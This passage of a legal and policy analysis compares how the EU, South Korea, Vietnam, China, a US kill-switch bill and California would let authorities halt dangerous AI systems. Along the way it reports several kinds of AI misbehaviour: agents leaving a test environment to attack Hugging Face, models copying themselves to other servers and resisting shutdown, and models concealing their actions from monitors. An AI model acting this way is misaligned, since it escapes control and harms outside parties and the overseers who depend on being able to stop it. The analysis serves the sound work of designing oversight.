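| 14 | The hospital's staff | They use a stop function, which the maker had to build in, to bring the system to a halt in a safe state |
| 26 | The hospital | It suspends use of the system and tells the maker and the national authority |
| 20 | The maker | It corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system and informs others who use it |
| 73 | The maker | It reports a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
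| 79–82 | The national authority | It investigates, orders corrective action and imposes its own measures if the company does not comply |
| 93 | The European Commission | It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The deployer acts first. If the hospital can't reach the maker, the hospital must report a serious incident to the authority. The joinery firm's owner had trouble reaching her contractor, who would probably count as the maker of her system because the large developer supplied only the model.

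The Act's procedure for national authorities works much like the "unable or unwilling" test. The authority gives the company a deadline of at most fifteen working days. If the company misses it, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 82, the authority can also require the company to act on a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

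Perez correctly objects that no public authority may use the stop function that Article 14 requires, but an authority could probably order the hospital to stop using the software, and the hospital's staff would press the button. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, and the "operators" to whom an authority may give orders include deployers. The authority would still have to investigate first, so such an order suits a fault that persists for weeks better than one that spreads in an hour.

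The Commission's power can affect more systems than the other powers can, because thousands of systems may be built on a single general-purpose model. A developer that defies the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same article also allows narrower restrictions, which would suit a problem with one hospital's software far better than withdrawing the model.

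Most of this ladder is not yet usable. According to the National Law Review, amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Articles 14, 20 and 26 are among the postponed duties. The articles on incident reports and national authorities are in a different part of the Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they rely so heavily on the high-risk category that they will probably have little effect until the postponed duties start.

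The Commission's power over general-purpose models was not postponed, so in December 2026 the Commission could order a developer to withdraw a model from the whole EU. The hospital, however, had no duty under the Act to stop using a dangerous system built on that model. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, might still require the hospital to act.

Even the complete ladder would do little to help the joinery firm. Its agent isn't high-risk, and the national authorities' powers are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Receiving four thousand unwanted hinges doesn't obviously threaten any of these.

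### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency may require the developer, provider or user of an intelligent information service to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. Unlike a power to withdraw a product from sale, this power lets an official have a running system shut down before anyone is hurt.

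But the law does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister may only recommend that companies adopt one, so an official could order a company to activate a function it doesn't have. Perez also doubts that the power could work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no body is dedicated to using it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only a power to order an operator, after an investigation, to end a violation. It mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision for funding research into how to implement it.

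Vietnam's AI law has applied since March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities may also order a suspension or recall "when necessary", without first showing that the company has failed to act. Systems that were already running have at least a year to comply, but the authorities can ask for one to be suspended if they determine that it could cause serious harm.

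China's July 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human companions require the provider to act first. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. The rules also require providers to plan for ending a service safely and to tell users before it ends. Few of the other instruments cover these practical steps. However, the rules apply to chat services, and none of the Chinese rules that Perez examined deals with halting an agent that is acting on other systems.

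### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind, so the government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

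The bill covers AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system or builds it into another, if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model for its first year. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. Lawmakers probably meant a company's revenue from all its large systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would update the definitions every year, could clarify this.

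Within 90 days of the bill's becoming law, the secretary would have to make rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated response, which could begin when there is evidence of a credible risk. The listed measures include slowing a system, limiting its computing, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill's text would only oblige the secretary to consider this framework, although the sponsors' announcement, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents it as something the bill would establish.

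**The emergency order.** The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event would count:

1. interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
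3. concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company under an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This check would be worthwhile, since OpenAI tried to shut down every version of its research model in July and overlooked one.

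**Challenges and penalties.** The company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to decide, and no response would count as a refusal, so the company might wait up to a week after the order for an answer. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

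A company that violated an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so defying an order would soon ruin it. For a company that earned $100 million a day, the maximum would be a fifth of its revenue, which it might pay for a few days if it believed the order was wrong. The secretary could impose the penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

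### What the bill would miss

The bill might not have applied to either the Hugging Face attack or the Fable 5 order, though its sponsors say it addresses the problems behind both.

The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap and notes that the bill covers systems offered to others, while one of the models involved was unreleased. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply once the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company's lawyers could argue that the attack was still part of the test. Congress could settle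 this by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

The Fable 5 case fails for a different reason. Nobody had publicly shown that the jailbreak had killed anyone, caused $100 million of damage or involved interference with a shutdown. The secretary would have to find that an incident "has occurred", so even a strong warning of an imminent attack would not be enough.

This condition matters less for concealment and resistance to shutdown, which are warning signs the secretary could act on before they caused any damage. The definition of loss of control also has no minimum level of harm and is broad enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions. The secretary could therefore have too little power before a likely disaster and too much after a trivial incident. Even so, the definition probably wouldn't cover the joinery firm's agent, because it was faithfully pursuing the goal in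 its stock file.

The secretary would also learn of many incidents late, because companies would have 15 days to report them. If the bill had applied to OpenAI's tests and the alert of 27 June had counted as a covered incident, the company's report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. With a 48-hour deadline, it would have been due on 29 June.

The order has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This test includes D from the stopping rule but leaves out C, the harm the stop itself would do. The secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. It should, because the companies with the most revenue are also likely to have the most hospitals as customers.

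The U.S. House of Representatives bill also sets no expiry date for a stop order and no conditions for a restart. A company that fixed the fault in a day would have no procedure for showing this except a petition, and the deadline for filing one might already have passed. Anthropic had the same problem in June.

The secretary also would not have to show that the company had failed to contain the system, and so could override a developer that was already doing everything possible. Another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave control of the shutdown with the company. That works if the company notices the problem and wants to stop it, but it provides no remedy if the company refuses.

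H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

### California

Many large AI developers are based in California, so a state law there could affect customers far beyond it. In 2024, the state legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability. Developers would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause to critical infrastructure.

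Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill* quotes his objection that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

In 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks and managing safety incidents. They must also report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting threshold as high, limited to deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. But according to Perez's account, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially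 increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York has a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, but neither law lets officials stop a model that has been reported to them.

California Governor Newsom reopened the question after the summer's incidents. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with independent organisations continually checking that it works, and a wider definition of the incidents companies must report. The order did not itself give anyone the power to shut a model down.

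UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the proposal in the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Officials could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

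Press accounts differ slightly on when the state could step in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system. Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, reports that it would also apply when they are unable to, and only in grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. Covering companies that are unable to contain a system is better, because a developer whose model has copied itself to someone else's servers may be willing to stop it and still need the state's help.

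Al Bayan also describes containment plans that developers would draw up with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to the report, copies already running on independent servers would be hard to stop, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and an imminent catastrophe within 24 hours.

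The state has not yet licensed the organisations needed to test the switch. Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria. The independence of these organisations is also in doubt because auditors want AI companies to keep working with them, as a METR employee told a state Senate hearing. The report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

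These proposals would fill several of the gaps in H.R. 9917:

| | What sets off the order | Must the company fail first? | When the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, national authorities | A system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Usually, since the company gets a deadline before the authority imposes its own measures | No detailed procedure |
| South Korea | Imminent harm to life or body | No | Not specified |
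| Vietnam | A serious incident | No | Not specified |
| H.R. 9917 | A covered incident that has occurred | No | Not specified |
| California's report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | Yes, according to press accounts | Once the imminent danger has passed |

People could still disagree about whether California's condition for ending an order has been met. A danger can pass because the developer has repaired the model or only because the model is switched off, in which case the danger returns when the model is restarted. A law based on the report should require evidence that the cause of the danger is gone.

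The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could propose bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, had said he would work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

### Whether the government should hold the switch

Supporters of a government switch argue that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems, as Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI says in the announcement by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. The sponsors add that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues that controls would help the industry because customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can stop them.

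The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll shows support for making companies build this capability, but not how many voters would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when to use it, which is more contentious.

Newsom's 2024 complaint about smaller models also applies to H.R. 9917, which would not cover any system trained for less than $100 million unless the secretary changed the definition. The bill would also do little about copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. A power that covers only large hosted models would still be useful during an incident involving one of them, provided that officials don't mistake it for complete protection. Newsom appears to have accepted a similar view, since he asks about a kill switch for frontier models in his own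 order.

Federal policy, by contrast, relies on voluntary measures. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary arrangements for testing new models, and its section on them states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House accord that he and six technology companies signed in September recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system. CalMatters reported that Trump wanted to speed up AI development because of competition from China.

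Anthropic, which has received an order itself, takes a position between the two. Perez quotes its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". H.R. 9917 would come closer to that standard than the government did in June, because the secretary would have to identify a covered incident and report the basis for the order to Congress. But the bill sets no deadline for that report, does not require the secretary to give the company reasons, and exempts the non-public information that companies submit from public-records laws. A company that suspected a political motive might wait weeks to learn what evidence the government had, and outsiders might never see it.

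Another difficulty with California's proposal is that a state order to halt a hosted model could take it away from hospitals in Ohio or Denmark, whose patients cannot vote in California. Two states might also disagree about the same model. Lieu has argued for federal rules by asking companies whether they would rather be regulated by one government or fifty.

He nevertheless wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would as first written bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let more protective state laws stand, but she had not published the revised text a week later. The original version could block California's plans for audits and faster incident reports. The reported description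 doesn't mention emergency shutdowns, so a state might keep the power to order one but lose much of the information it needs to use that power well.
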